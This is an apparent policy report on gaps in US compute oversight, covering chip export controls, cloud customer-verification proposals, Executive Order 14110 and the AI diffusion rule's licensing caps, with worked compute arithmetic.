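# Offshore Cloud Access and Smuggled Chips as Gaps in National Compute Oversight

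## Why governments watch chips, and where a government's reach ends

Compute oversight is a government's effort to monitor or control the training of powerful AI models by watching the chips used for training, the data centres that house them and the cloud companies that rent them out. The United States has gone furthest with it. Since October 2022 its export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, citing the military uses of the AI those chips can train (BIS, 2023). A developer can get round such oversight by renting chips in another country or by obtaining chips that someone has diverted from the buyer named on the paperwork. How much a country can see or control beyond its borders depends largely on what it can do about these two routes.

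### The machinery

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for AI calculations, mainly multiplying large grids of numbers. Nvidia's H100, announced in 2022, is still the usual unit of comparison, though newer chips are faster. A server typically holds eight accelerators. A data centre is a building that houses servers and supplies their power, cooling and network connections.

In a training run, thousands of accelerators work together for weeks or months. They process a huge body of text or other data and gradually adjust the billions of numbers (the "weights") that make up the model. Using the finished model, called inference, takes far less hardware per user.

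Many AI developers own no chips. They rent time on a cloud provider's machines, logging in over a network to upload code and data, then downloading the trained weights at the end. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024), which makes the standard case for watching hardware, notes that most AI development happens this way. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the rental market outside China.

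### Why hardware is easier to watch than code

Sastry and colleagues rest their case on four properties: detectability, excludability, quantifiability and a concentrated supply chain.

Large-scale training is detectable because it takes tens of thousands of chips, up to dozens of megawatts of power, a building that can cover several football fields, and permits for all of it. Smaller operations are harder to detect. At 10.2 kilowatts per eight-chip H100 server, a cluster of 1,000 chips needs about 1.3 megawatts before cooling, which would hardly stand out in an industrial district. Most large data centres do ordinary computing, and a satellite picture of even a very large one doesn't show what its machines are computing or for whom, so the owner would have to report that information.

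Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can keep others from using it, by unplugging it if necessary. Two users also cannot have the same computing time at once. Code and data have neither quality. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Trained models travel just as easily. The weights of the leading open models total around one terabyte (Barnett 2026, *The Closing Window*), which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

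Chips are also far easier to measure with confidence than a research team's talent, because an inspector can count them and look up their speed.

The supply chain has very few firms at its critical points. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC of Taiwan uses them to manufacture the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. Nvidia, in California, designs most of these chips; Sastry and colleagues put its share of data-centre graphics processors (GPUs, the main type of accelerator) at over 90%, on figures from 2023 and earlier. Designer and manufacturer are separate companies in separate countries, which matters for the law. For example, *NVIDIA Hopper GPU* (Choquette, 2022) lists Nvidia's H100 as a product of TSMC's 4N process. Google and Amazon now design their own accelerators but also rely on TSMC.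 The fast memory that sits beside the processor comes mainly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. In August 2026, Barnett still found the whole chain extremely concentrated. The main exception is China, where Huawei designs accelerators and SMIC manufactures them, outside the reach of any foreign regulator.

The concentration of chip manufacturing helps a government most when chips leave the factory. Barnett judges that tracking new chips is considerably easier than tracking chips already sold and distributed, and both offshore rental and diversion happen after the sale.

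### How to count compute

The compute that goes into a training run is the product of four quantities:

training compute = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. It is below 100% because the chip spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Computing Power's *Glossary*, a reference site on AI hardware, lists the H100's peak as 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That figure is for the server version; a plug-in card sold under the same name is slower. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, but it applies only when the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zero, which is rarely possible in ordinary training.

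A cluster of 1,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40% utilisation performs about 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations (1,000 chips × 989 × 10¹² operations per second × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds). In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the threshold for reporting a general-purpose model to the US government at 10²⁶ operations, which no publicly known model had then reached. Reaching it in 90 days at the same utilisation would take roughly 32,500 H100s. Barnett puts the hardware for a frontier model at 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs.

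A regulator can also use the formula without seeing any code. If it knows how many chips a developer had and for how long, it can calculate the most training compute the developer could have used. But as methods improve, the same compute can produce a more capable model. In the estimates that Barnett collects, the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A result that takes 1,000 H100s for 90 days this year would take about 330 H100s for the same period next year at the slowest rate, and about 17 at the fastest. The range is too wide for anyone to say with confidence how long a given threshold will stay useful, but the compute needed is falling, and smaller clusters are harder to find.

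US export rules use a different measure, total processing performance (TPP), which describes the chip rather than the run. TPP is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. For the H100 that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Multiplying by bit length stops a seller from changing the score by quoting a different number format. Nvidia describes the H100 as twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so its 8-bit score is 1,978 × 8, which is the same. The rules take the highest score across formats and ignore the speed-up from skipping zeros.

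Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of many chips. The US rule of November 2026 on remote access uses a threshold of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s. Aggregate TPP measures capacity without accounting for time, so 760 chips score the same whether a customer has them for a week or a year, although a year provides about fifty times as much training compute.

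| H100s | Operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation | Aggregate TPP | Power for the servers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 15.8 million | 1.3 MW |
| 10,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 158 million | 13 MW |
| 32,500 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 514 million | 41 MW |
| 100,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 billion | 128 MW |

### The legal hooks

A government needs jurisdiction before it can demand a report or forbid a sale. For compute, it can base that jurisdiction on where the chips are, on the companies involved, or on the chips themselves.

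Territory is the strongest of these. A state can inspect a data centre on its own soil, question the staff, and cut the power if necessary, but it can't do so on another state's soil. If a Chinese company rents an American chip in a Malaysian data centre, only Malaysia, as the host country, can send officials in.

Jurisdiction over companies extends further. An American cloud provider remains under American law when it opens a site in Singapore, so Washington can order it to check who its customers are. US rules also apply a headquarters test to the companies that receive chips. According to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country (the countries under a US arms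 embargo, including China). This applies even if the company itself is located elsewhere. The test therefore covers the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company, but it is the seller who must apply for the licence, and Washington gains no general authority over the Chinese parent.

The chip itself is the most unusual basis for jurisdiction. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS applies, cover "all U.S. origin items wherever located", according to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. They can require a licence to send an item from one foreign country to another (a reexport) or to transfer it to a new holder or a new use within one country (an in-country transfer).

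An H100 that goes straight from Taiwan to Malaysia, however, has never been in the United States and is not of US origin in the ordinary sense. BIS claims jurisdiction over it through the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, a chip made abroad is subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of certain listed US technology or software, or if it is made in a plant where an essential piece of equipment is itself such a product. Almost every leading-edge plant outside China depends on American tools, so the rule covers nearly all advanced accelerators. For advanced AI chips, the rule applies whatever the destination, and Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule kept this worldwide scope.

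An item subject to the EAR needs a licence only in some cases, depending on the type of chip, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Many of the rules also apply only if the seller knows, or has reason to know, of the forbidden destination or use, so a seller deceived by a front company may have broken no rule.

Jurisdiction over a chip also doesn't give a government any way to track it. BIS can fine a company that moved chips without a licence, refuse future licences, or put a foreign firm on its Entity List, which cuts the firm off from controlled goods unless BIS grants a licence, but it first has to find out about the violation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that the chip controls as a whole depend on abilities they do not provide, namely verifying the end user after the sale, detecting diversion through third countries, and keeping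 restricted parties from getting equivalent compute through the cloud.

### Two different gaps

In offshore rental, a lawful provider holds the chips. It bought them openly, often under a US licence or in a country where it needed none, and it has a contract, an invoice and at least the name of a customer. The developer is elsewhere, perhaps in a country that could not have imported the same chips. No chip changes hands when the developer logs in, so rules on shipping goods barely apply. When it announced the remote-access rule, BIS (2026) said that customers could get round the limits on physical shipments by using data centres in third countries.

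The overseeing state lacks a report on who uses the chips remotely, but it can get one from the cloud provider, as a US rule of January 2026 shows. To get a licence for certain chip exports, the applicant must list remote users who are in China or seven other places, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there (Federal Register, 2026). The company that receives the chips must also run know-your-customer (KYC) checks to establish who its customers are. The government has leverage because the provider wants to buy more chips. But the provider may not know who is really renting its chips, because a customer can sign the contract through a shell company.

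In diversion, someone declares one buyer or destination and sends the chips to another, which leaves no provider that answers to the overseeing state and can inform it. Moving controlled chips to a forbidden user without a licence is already an offence, but the state has no sign of where the chips are. Barnett points out that smuggled chips may lack the formal records that let investigators trace goods through banks and supply chains. A new reporting duty would do little about this, because the people holding the chips are already breaking the law and would not comply.

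A single case can involve both chip diversion and offshore cloud access. For example, a business may build a cluster from diverted chips and rent it out with ordinary contracts and customer support. Such a case should be classified by whether anyone who knows what the chips are being used for is accountable to the overseeing government. If nobody is, it counts as diversion, even if the data centre looks legitimate.

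A rule against one gap can also widen the other. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative move demand from channels that auditors can examine to offshore providers and illicit supply, so governments see less than before. This is plausible, and it is a serious objection to banning lawful rental altogether. How much demand moves depends on price and the risk of getting caught. Smuggled chips cost more and are hard to assemble into a large, properly maintained cluster, so some demand would probably go unmet.

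### Knowing of a run and stopping it

Sastry and colleagues distinguish visibility (being able to see who is developing what) from enforcement (being able to respond when someone breaks a rule). Governments often have one without the other. Executive Order 14110 required American companies to tell the government about very large training runs, but they did not need its permission to start. An export licence, by contrast, lets BIS decide where chips go, but alone gives it little information about what they later compute.

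A state's power to stop a run outside its own territory is mostly indirect. It can withhold the next shipment, but chips already in place keep working. BIS acknowledged this in its May 2026 guidance, which said that bona fide data centre operators did not have to stop using the chips they had. The provider can end a run the same day by disconnecting the customer, and the host country can order the provider to do so, so an overseeing state has to work through one of them. If the chips were diverted, the holder will not cooperate. The state then depends on the host country, which must be willing to act and must be told which building to search.

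A government's reach depends as much on when it learns of a training run as on its legal authority. Sastry and colleagues write that before the 2023 order, the US government typically learned of advanced new models only after their public announcement, when training was already over. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train can run on a few GPUs in a single cluster, and Barnett argues that once it exists, outsiders may have no way to verify that its owner has deleted every copy. A government that hears of the 90-day run on day 20 can still ask a provider or a host country to end it. If it hears on day 100, it can find out who has the model and perhaps deny that developer its next chips.

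## 2022 to 2024: controls on shipping chips and the first plans to watch the cloud

The first US chip controls only stopped shipments and gave the government almost no information about who was training what. In late August 2022 the government notified the American chip designers Nvidia and AMD that they would need a licence to export certain chips to China, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer Related Export Controls* (2022). A general rule followed on 7 October. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited reports that Chinese companies were using controlled chips in data centres abroad. Researchers and officials also began planning ways to make cloud providers identify their customers, but none of those plans was in force by 2026.

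### Chips bound for China

The October 2022 rule added the most powerful accelerators, and computers containing them, to the Commerce Control List, which covers goods that may need an export licence. Anyone sending one to China or Macau now needed a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) also required licences for goods going to supercomputers and certain chip plants in China, and widened the foreign direct product rule to cover advanced chips made outside the United States.

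This control applied only to chips that passed two thresholds, one for processing power (4,800 on an early version of the TPP scale) and one for how fast the chip exchanged data with other chips. A designer could therefore keep a chip's full processing power, slow its connections and sell it to China freely. BIS conceded in October 2023 that some uncontrolled chips could train AI models nearly as well as controlled ones.

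Its revised rule, in effect from 17 November 2023, dropped the connection test. The strictest control now covered data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, about a third of an H100's. It also covered those with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) was at least 5.92. The density test stops a buyer from replacing one large chip with several small ones. A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the main threshold, but would still need a licence because it would be as dense as the whole chip. For a band of weaker chips, the seller could notify BIS and wait up to 25 days for an objection.

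### Chinese companies outside China

The 2022 licence requirement for chips depended on their destination, so a Chinese company could have a subsidiary in another country buy them and install them there. BIS wrote in 2023 that credible press reports had identified Chinese companies doing this, and also "accessing and operating" data centres outside China that held controlled chips.

BIS responded by extending the licence requirement well beyond China, to Country Groups D:1 and D:4, which it uses for countries that raise concerns about national security or missile technology, and to the arms-embargoed countries of D:5. It exempted countries that also belonged to either of two groups of closer partners. A buyer in a D:4 country such as the United Arab Emirates could normally expect approval, but BIS would at least learn the buyer's name before the chips left.

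The same rule introduced the headquarters test for chips. A seller now needed a licence to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world, and BIS would normally refuse to grant one. The test depended on what the seller knew about the recipient, and BIS asked for comments on whether sellers could get the ownership information they needed.

### Rented access in the 2023 rule

BIS said the headquarters test was meant to stop companies from "setting up cloud or data servers in other countries" to continue training their models. The test covered a Chinese company that owned a data centre abroad, but not a Chinese developer that rented computing power from a Malaysian or American company, because the developer received no chips.

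BIS knew about this gap. A commenter on the 2022 rule had pointed out that Chinese users could move their work to rented computers in other countries, possibly including the United States, and asked what BIS intended. The commenter mentioned two BIS advisory opinions on cloud computing, from 2009 and 2011. In the 2009 opinion, BIS had treated selling computing capacity over a network as a service outside the EAR. BIS replied in 2023 that it was "also concerned" and was still considering a response.

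The rule contained only a request for comments, due by 18 December 2023. BIS asked what further rules might be needed for cloud customers developing large models with dangerous capabilities. It also asked providers how they would recognise such a customer and whether they could comply. BIS also described a hardware product of up to 256 accelerators that would communicate quickly with one another but only very slowly with anything outside, so that nobody could join many of these products together for a large training run. This limit would apply to remote users as much as owners, but BIS was only inviting designs that would be hard to circumvent.

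Public evidence of Chinese rental was thin at this point, showing that the practice existed but not its scale. BIS named no companies and gave no number of chips. In the same month, Egan and Heim (2023) wrote in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that Chinese users could reach controlled chips through the cloud with no formal oversight. They cited *Chinese Firms Are Evading Chip Controls*, an earlier article by Heim and two co-authors. They also reported an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide had more than 10 megawatts of capacity, enough for a large training run. Only a minority of these held AI chips, and the exact number was unknown. Detailed accounts of particular Chinese developers and foreign data centres came mostly from 2025 onwards.

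Some members of Congress wanted an immediate ban. A July 2023 bill would have prohibited support for the remote use of controlled chips by actors in China or Macau. The Remote Access Security Act later addressed the same problem.

### Borrowing from the banks

Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban. They expected American cloud companies to lose business under one while China built its own capacity or found access elsewhere. They also thought renting out chips gave the United States more control than selling them, since a cloud provider can meter each customer's use and cut it off at any time.

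Egan and Heim instead proposed making compute providers check customers as banks do. A US provider would investigate any customer approaching a set amount of compute, initially about what OpenAI had used to train GPT-4. It would identify the customer's directors and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control the company) and check their details against official registries. If the customer matched a government list of risk signs, the provider would report it to a new unit in the Commerce Department. The signs might include unexplained funding, directors affiliated with research institutes in a country of concern, or heavy data traffic to such a country. Egan and Heim also wanted BIS to require a licence before a provider could supply this much compute to a company on the Entity List.

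Such a scheme could have given the government notice of a training run before it began, because a customer who wants thousands of connected chips usually has to reserve them and negotiate with the provider's sales staff. For customers whose use grew gradually, Egan and Heim suggested warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold.

After US banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, some customers avoided the reports by splitting their money into smaller deposits. An AI developer could likewise evade such checks by dividing a project among several providers, and antitrust law might restrict the providers from sharing information. Banks also largely ignored the reporting rules until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports.

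Shell companies were another problem. Egan and Heim hoped that a US requirement to disclose beneficial owners, due to start in January 2024, would make it easier to identify who owned them. But in August 2026 the Treasury permanently ended the requirement for US companies and committed to erasing the records that US persons had already filed, according to PPC Land's *FinCEN drops US ownership filings* (2026). Even if it had remained, the requirement would have done little about a shell company registered only in Singapore.

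Heim, Fist and colleagues concluded in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that billing records were enough for a provider to calculate an upper limit on a customer's compute, without reading the customer's code or data. Telling training apart from other work is harder, but providers can look at network traffic and at how steadily the chips are working. Six commercial providers told the researchers that they often collected such data already. In one published experiment, a classifier distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95% accuracy on a dataset of more than 3,000 jobs. But researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a few hardware set-ups, and none of the customers was trying to hide anything. Heim and colleagues thought that even a 5% error rate might be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to the government.

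They proposed that providers check domestic as well as foreign customers, and that Commerce use the results to verify what AI developers reported about themselves. To protect privacy, a provider could report only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. They also wanted new legal powers to make a provider stop a training run. The two papers influenced how people discussed the cloud, but neither scheme became law. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (June 2025) still described KYC for large-scale cloud compute as a proposal.

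### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 was the first attempt to put this kind of reporting into practice. It required companies developing models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, how they protected the weights and how the models did in safety tests. It also required anyone in the United States with a cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second to report its location and computing power. Both requirements relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from American industry.

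Foreign customers came under a different law, which gives the president emergency powers over dealings with foreigners. The White House (2023) told Commerce to propose a rule within 90 days requiring US cloud providers to report any foreign person who used their service to train a large model. The order itself did not require providers to do anything. Each report would have to give at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. A foreign company that resold a US provider's service would report its own foreign customers to the provider, which would pass the information to Commerce. The provider would have to stop supplying any reseller that refused.

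The definition of a large model narrowed the reporting requirement. Unless Commerce chose other criteria, a training run had to exceed 10²⁶ operations and take place on a cluster in a single data centre with a capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. That capacity equals about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed, or 50,000 at their 8-bit speed. A foreign customer could have exceeded 10²⁶ operations in 90 days with about 32,500 H100s without triggering a report. Heim and colleagues acknowledged that the cluster threshold would miss some facilities capable of training frontier models.

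President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as defunct. Developers and cluster owners no longer had to report under the order, and the Commerce Department was no longer instructed to collect reports on foreign training runs.

### The January 2024 proposal

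On 29 January 2024, Commerce published a draft of the cloud rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The draft combined the new training reports with a plan from Executive Order 13984, which President Trump had signed on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. That order told Commerce to make US cloud providers verify their foreign customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) said the draft took account of comments it had gathered on the order since September 2021.

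The 2021 order targeted hackers who rent American servers. Because a hacker needs only a small account, the draft required providers to identify every foreign customer, however little compute they used. According to the law firm Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, providers would collect names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses. They would also investigate foreign beneficial owners, including anyone who held at least 25% of the customer. If a provider could not verify a customer, it would have to take further steps, such as monitoring the account more closely or closing it.

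The provider would keep most of this information itself but would report large training runs by foreign customers to Commerce. Commerce could also order providers to restrict a foreign customer, or a whole country, with a record of using US cloud services for cyberattacks. Heim and colleagues noted that this power did not let Commerce stop a foreign customer from training a model that someone might misuse later.

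Industry objected strongly. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, warned of harm to many kinds of businesses, to users' privacy and ultimately to national security. A government advisory committee had already questioned whether identity checks on all foreign customers would do much against cyberattacks. These objections are serious for checks on millions of small accounts, but they have less force against reports on the few customers who can afford a frontier training run, which is why Egan and Heim had wanted a high threshold.

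The draft never got past the proposal stage. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy collected in March 2025, lists it as proposed but not enacted. Revoking Biden's order did not remove the basis for the identity checks, which came from a separate order, Executive Order 13984. But when the government imposed customer checks in January 2026, it made them a condition of certain chip licences.

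### Foreign operators with American chips

If Commerce had finished the rule in 2024 and a Chinese developer had then sought H100s in Malaysia, the outcome would have depended on who ran the data centre, because Malaysia was in none of the country groups that needed a licence for the chips.

| Operator of the Malaysian data centre | Licence needed to buy H100s, from November 2023 | Duty to identify the Chinese customer under the 2024 draft |
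|---|---|---|
| US cloud provider itself | No | Yes |
| Foreign subsidiary of a US provider | No | No |
| Local reseller of a US provider's service | Buys no chips | Yes, through the US provider |
| Malaysian company with its own chips | No | No |
| Subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes, normally refused | No |

The most surprising gap is the foreign subsidiaries of US providers. Commerce clarified that its draft did not cover them, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* (2024). Washington could have closed this gap by changing the draft, because it has authority over the American parent. It had no such authority over a Malaysian company that had bought its chips openly and did not resell another company's service. The EAR still applied to the chips, but in 2024 the regulations did not require the owner to disclose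 who was using them.

Foreign cloud providers were a smaller gap in 2023 than they later became. Egan and Heim noted that American technology companies owned most of the world's large data centres, so even a purely American scheme to monitor cloud customers would have covered a large part of the market. But the customers it missed would probably have included those with the most to hide. Heim and colleagues warned that action by one country could drive high-risk projects to places with less scrutiny, and they called for research on how readily customers would move. To move, a customer needed a foreign operator with thousands of well-connected chips, and few such operators existed at first. But the October 2023 rule let non-Chinese companies in countries like Malaysia buy as many chips as they could get.

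Both groups of researchers saw that the United States would need other governments' help. Egan and Heim recommended starting with diplomacy, especially in Europe and Japan, and building an international body like the one that sets standards against money laundering. Heim and colleagues suggested that a US provider could report an allied country's customers to that country's government, which would share some information with Washington. They also discussed a "club" in which countries would get advanced chips only if they supervised their compute providers. The club would give host countries a reason to cooperate and would cover operators beyond the reach of rules on American clouds. But it would also put American chip sales at risk, and it would work only while the United States and its partners made the best chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration turned to worldwide chip licensing.

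## January 2025: how the AI diffusion rule was meant to work

A week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule that required a US licence for advanced AI chips sent to any country. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule, took effect on 13 January 2025 but gave exporters until 15 May to comply. It had seemed likely to last, since Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion a step forward* (2025) judged that it had support in both parties, and the Biden administration said it had consulted its successor. But in May 2025 BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

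The AI diffusion rule would have given the US government more information about compute in other countries than any other version of its chip controls. Before the rule, a company in Poland or Malaysia could buy 20,000 H100s without BIS knowing about the order.

### A licence for every destination

The October 2023 controls covered certain countries, plus companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever those companies operated. BIS (2025) extended the licence requirement for the most powerful data-centre chips to all destinations and widened the foreign direct product rule to match. An H100 shipped directly from Taiwan to Chile would have needed a licence, as would one from California. The outcome then depended on where the buyer was and where its ultimate parent was headquartered.

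The most favoured group was the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A company with both its headquarters and its data centre in these countries could buy unlimited chips under a licence exception after certifying how it would use them. The exception did not cover a French company's data centre in Malaysia or a Malaysian company's data centre in France, so BIS would at least have seen a licence application.

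Macau and the D:5 countries, including China, faced the tightest restrictions. BIS would apply a presumption of denial to any application from a buyer there, or from a company based there that wanted chips elsewhere.

All other countries were in the middle group, including Poland, Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* counts about 120 countries in this group. BIS would review their applications with a presumption of approval until a country reached its national allocation, and would then refuse them.

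Small orders were exempt from most of these controls. BIS's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* let a buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s, unless the buyer or its parent was based in Macau or a D:5 country. *New BIS License Type C75*, a notice to exporters, describes such quantities as well below what the most advanced models need. Indeed, at 40% utilisation, 1,700 H100s would take about 4.7 years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

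### One country's allocation, in H100s

Each middle-group country had an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, a figure that also appears in eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability*, from the online edition of the US regulations. At 15,824 TPP per H100, that comes to:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900 H100s

The allocation was a ceiling for the whole country over all three years. Chips licensed in 2025 would have left less for 2026 and 2027, though chips imported before 2025 did not count. Newer chips would have used up the allocation faster. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the allocation would have covered only about 22,000 of them.

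The allocation was still big enough for a frontier-scale training run. An operator that put all 49,900 H100s in a single cluster could have passed 10²⁶ operations in about 59 days at 40% utilisation. The cap limited how many such clusters a country could have, and BIS needed other conditions to control what operators trained on them.

Suppose a Malaysian operator wanted 60,000 H100s, or about 949 million TPP. Ordinary licences would have left it some 10,000 chips short even if no one else in Malaysia had bought any. If the Malaysian government had negotiated security assurances with Washington, BIS could have raised Malaysia's allocation by up to 100%, to about 99,800 H100s. The operator would still have had to share that allocation with other Malaysian buyers, and BIS listed no countries as having given such assurances when it published the rule.

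The operator's better option was to become a National Validated End User, a company that BIS had approved to receive chips for its data centres in one country. Each such company had its own ceiling, separate from the national allocation, which started at about 40,000 H100s in the first quarter of 2025 and rose to 60,000 in the second, 100,000 by the end of the year, 270,000 by the end of 2026 and 320,000 in 2027. The Malaysian operator could have had its 60,000 chips from the second quarter of 2025 if BIS had approved it by then. For a company from the middle group, approval also required an arrangement between its government and the United States.

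Companies from the allied group could also become Universal Validated End Users, which needed only one authorisation to build data centres anywhere outside Macau and the D:5 countries, according to *New BIS License Types C76*. Each could put at most 25% of the AI computing power it owned outside the allied group, and at most 7% in any single country there. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States.

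An American provider that owned the equivalent of one million H100s could therefore have put up to 250,000 in the middle group as a whole, with no more than 70,000 in Malaysia. To put 60,000 in Malaysia, it would have needed about 857,000 worldwide. Only the largest cloud companies were close to that size, but the number of chips they could place abroad would have grown with every data centre they built at home. The ratios favoured foreign data centres owned by companies already under US authority.

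### Closed weights and rented training

The rule was also the first to control the export of AI models themselves. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes a new category for the weights of closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. BIS used training compute as a stand-in for ability. Exporting these weights to any country would require a licence, which BIS would refuse by default if the recipient was based outside the allied group. Allied companies could use an exception to store the weights in secure facilities, including those in middle-group countries.

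The rule exempted published model weights. National Law Review points out that the compute threshold for controlling other weights could rise, because BIS excluded any model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published one. A developer anywhere could therefore have loosened the control by releasing a larger open model.

The control could also apply to models trained abroad. BIS adapted the foreign direct product rule by treating a data centre as the "plant" and the weights as its product. If a data centre in Malaysia used controlled chips, any closed model trained there that exceeded the threshold was subject to the EAR, whoever developed it. A Chinese developer would have needed a US licence to take its own weights home, and BIS would normally have refused.

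Customs officers could not have enforced the licence requirement for exporting model weights at the border, so in practice the burden fell on cloud providers. BIS added a "red flag", its term for a warning sign that a seller must look into, for anyone renting out computing power to help train a covered model for a customer based outside the allied group. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the weights. If it went ahead and the customer exported them without a licence, the provider might have aided a violation. Renting out computing power was still not an export in itself, but BIS could regulate some of it by controlling the export of the resulting weights.

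Authorised data-centre operators faced a more direct restriction. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, which copies the conditions they had to accept, forbids them to train a covered model outside the allied countries, or to rent computing power for that purpose to a company based outside them, unless BIS agrees. The ban covered training "in whole or in part", so a customer could not avoid it by splitting a run between sites. It applied even to an American lab that wanted to train a model in the Emirates. Buyers in the allied group had to promise not to rent computing power to companies based outside the group for such training. The rule's text did not require an equivalent promise from ordinary licence holders in the middle group, although BIS could add conditions to a licence.

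These provisions did not restrict most rental. Authorised operators could offer inference to customers anywhere, except military and intelligence bodies in China and the other D:5 countries. Training runs below 10²⁶ operations also needed no permission, which left a large gap. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that its V3 model of December 2024 used 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word) and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. A developer could have rented chips in Malaysia to train a similar model without triggering the ban or the red flag.

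Another difficulty was that the conditions did not apply when developers intentionally published their model weights, as many leading Chinese developers did. The conditions also did not explain how a provider should treat a customer who promised to release a very large model at the end of training and then kept it private.

### Where the chips could go after delivery

The rule countered diversion partly by limiting supply. A smuggler who buys through a third country needs that country to import more chips than it uses. The rule capped ordinary licences at 49,900 H100s per country over three years, so large-scale diversion would have used up chips that local companies wanted and given them a reason to complain. Applicants also had to submit a purchase order, and BIS would generally license only the quantity on it. The licence would normally expire after one year instead of the usual four,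 which made it harder to stockpile licences.

The rule also made authorised operators account for chips after delivery. They had to report their inventories twice a year, keep records for five years and accept audits, including site visits. They also had to have a secure shipping plan, report thefts within 30 days and dispose of old chips verifiably. An applicant for national status had to show how it could prove that chips had stayed in the authorised country. BIS suggested measuring ping time, the time a signal takes to travel from a chip to a nearby secure server and back. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a very short ping time shows that the chip is close to the server.

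Other conditions dealt with the people and equipment around the chips:

- An accredited assessor had to certify each year that the data centre met FedRAMP High, a demanding US standard for government cloud services.
- Server rooms could have no windows. The site needed a constant guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response.
- Operators had to report most Chinese ownership stakes and vet anyone with unescorted access.
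- They also had to show that they no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from companies based in China.

Operators had until January 2026 to meet some of the security standards. An operator that broke the conditions would lose its authorised status and perhaps access to future chips, which could matter more to a growing cloud company than a fine. But the conditions bound only companies that had applied for the status.

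The small-order exception was the weakest point. It had no national cap, and orders under it did not count against a country's allocation. Thirty unrelated buyers in one country could each have imported 1,700 H100s in a year, for a total of 51,000, more than the country's three-year allocation. BIS tried to prevent this by applying the limit to the ultimate parent company, so that one group could not order through many subsidiaries, and by excluding sales through distributors. It also barred transfers to a new holder within the country. These rules would not have stopped someone from setting up thirty front companies with different owners on paper, because each buyer certified its own eligibility. Anthropic, an American AI developer that supported the rule, asked the government in April 2025 to lower the limit for the middle group because of smuggling.

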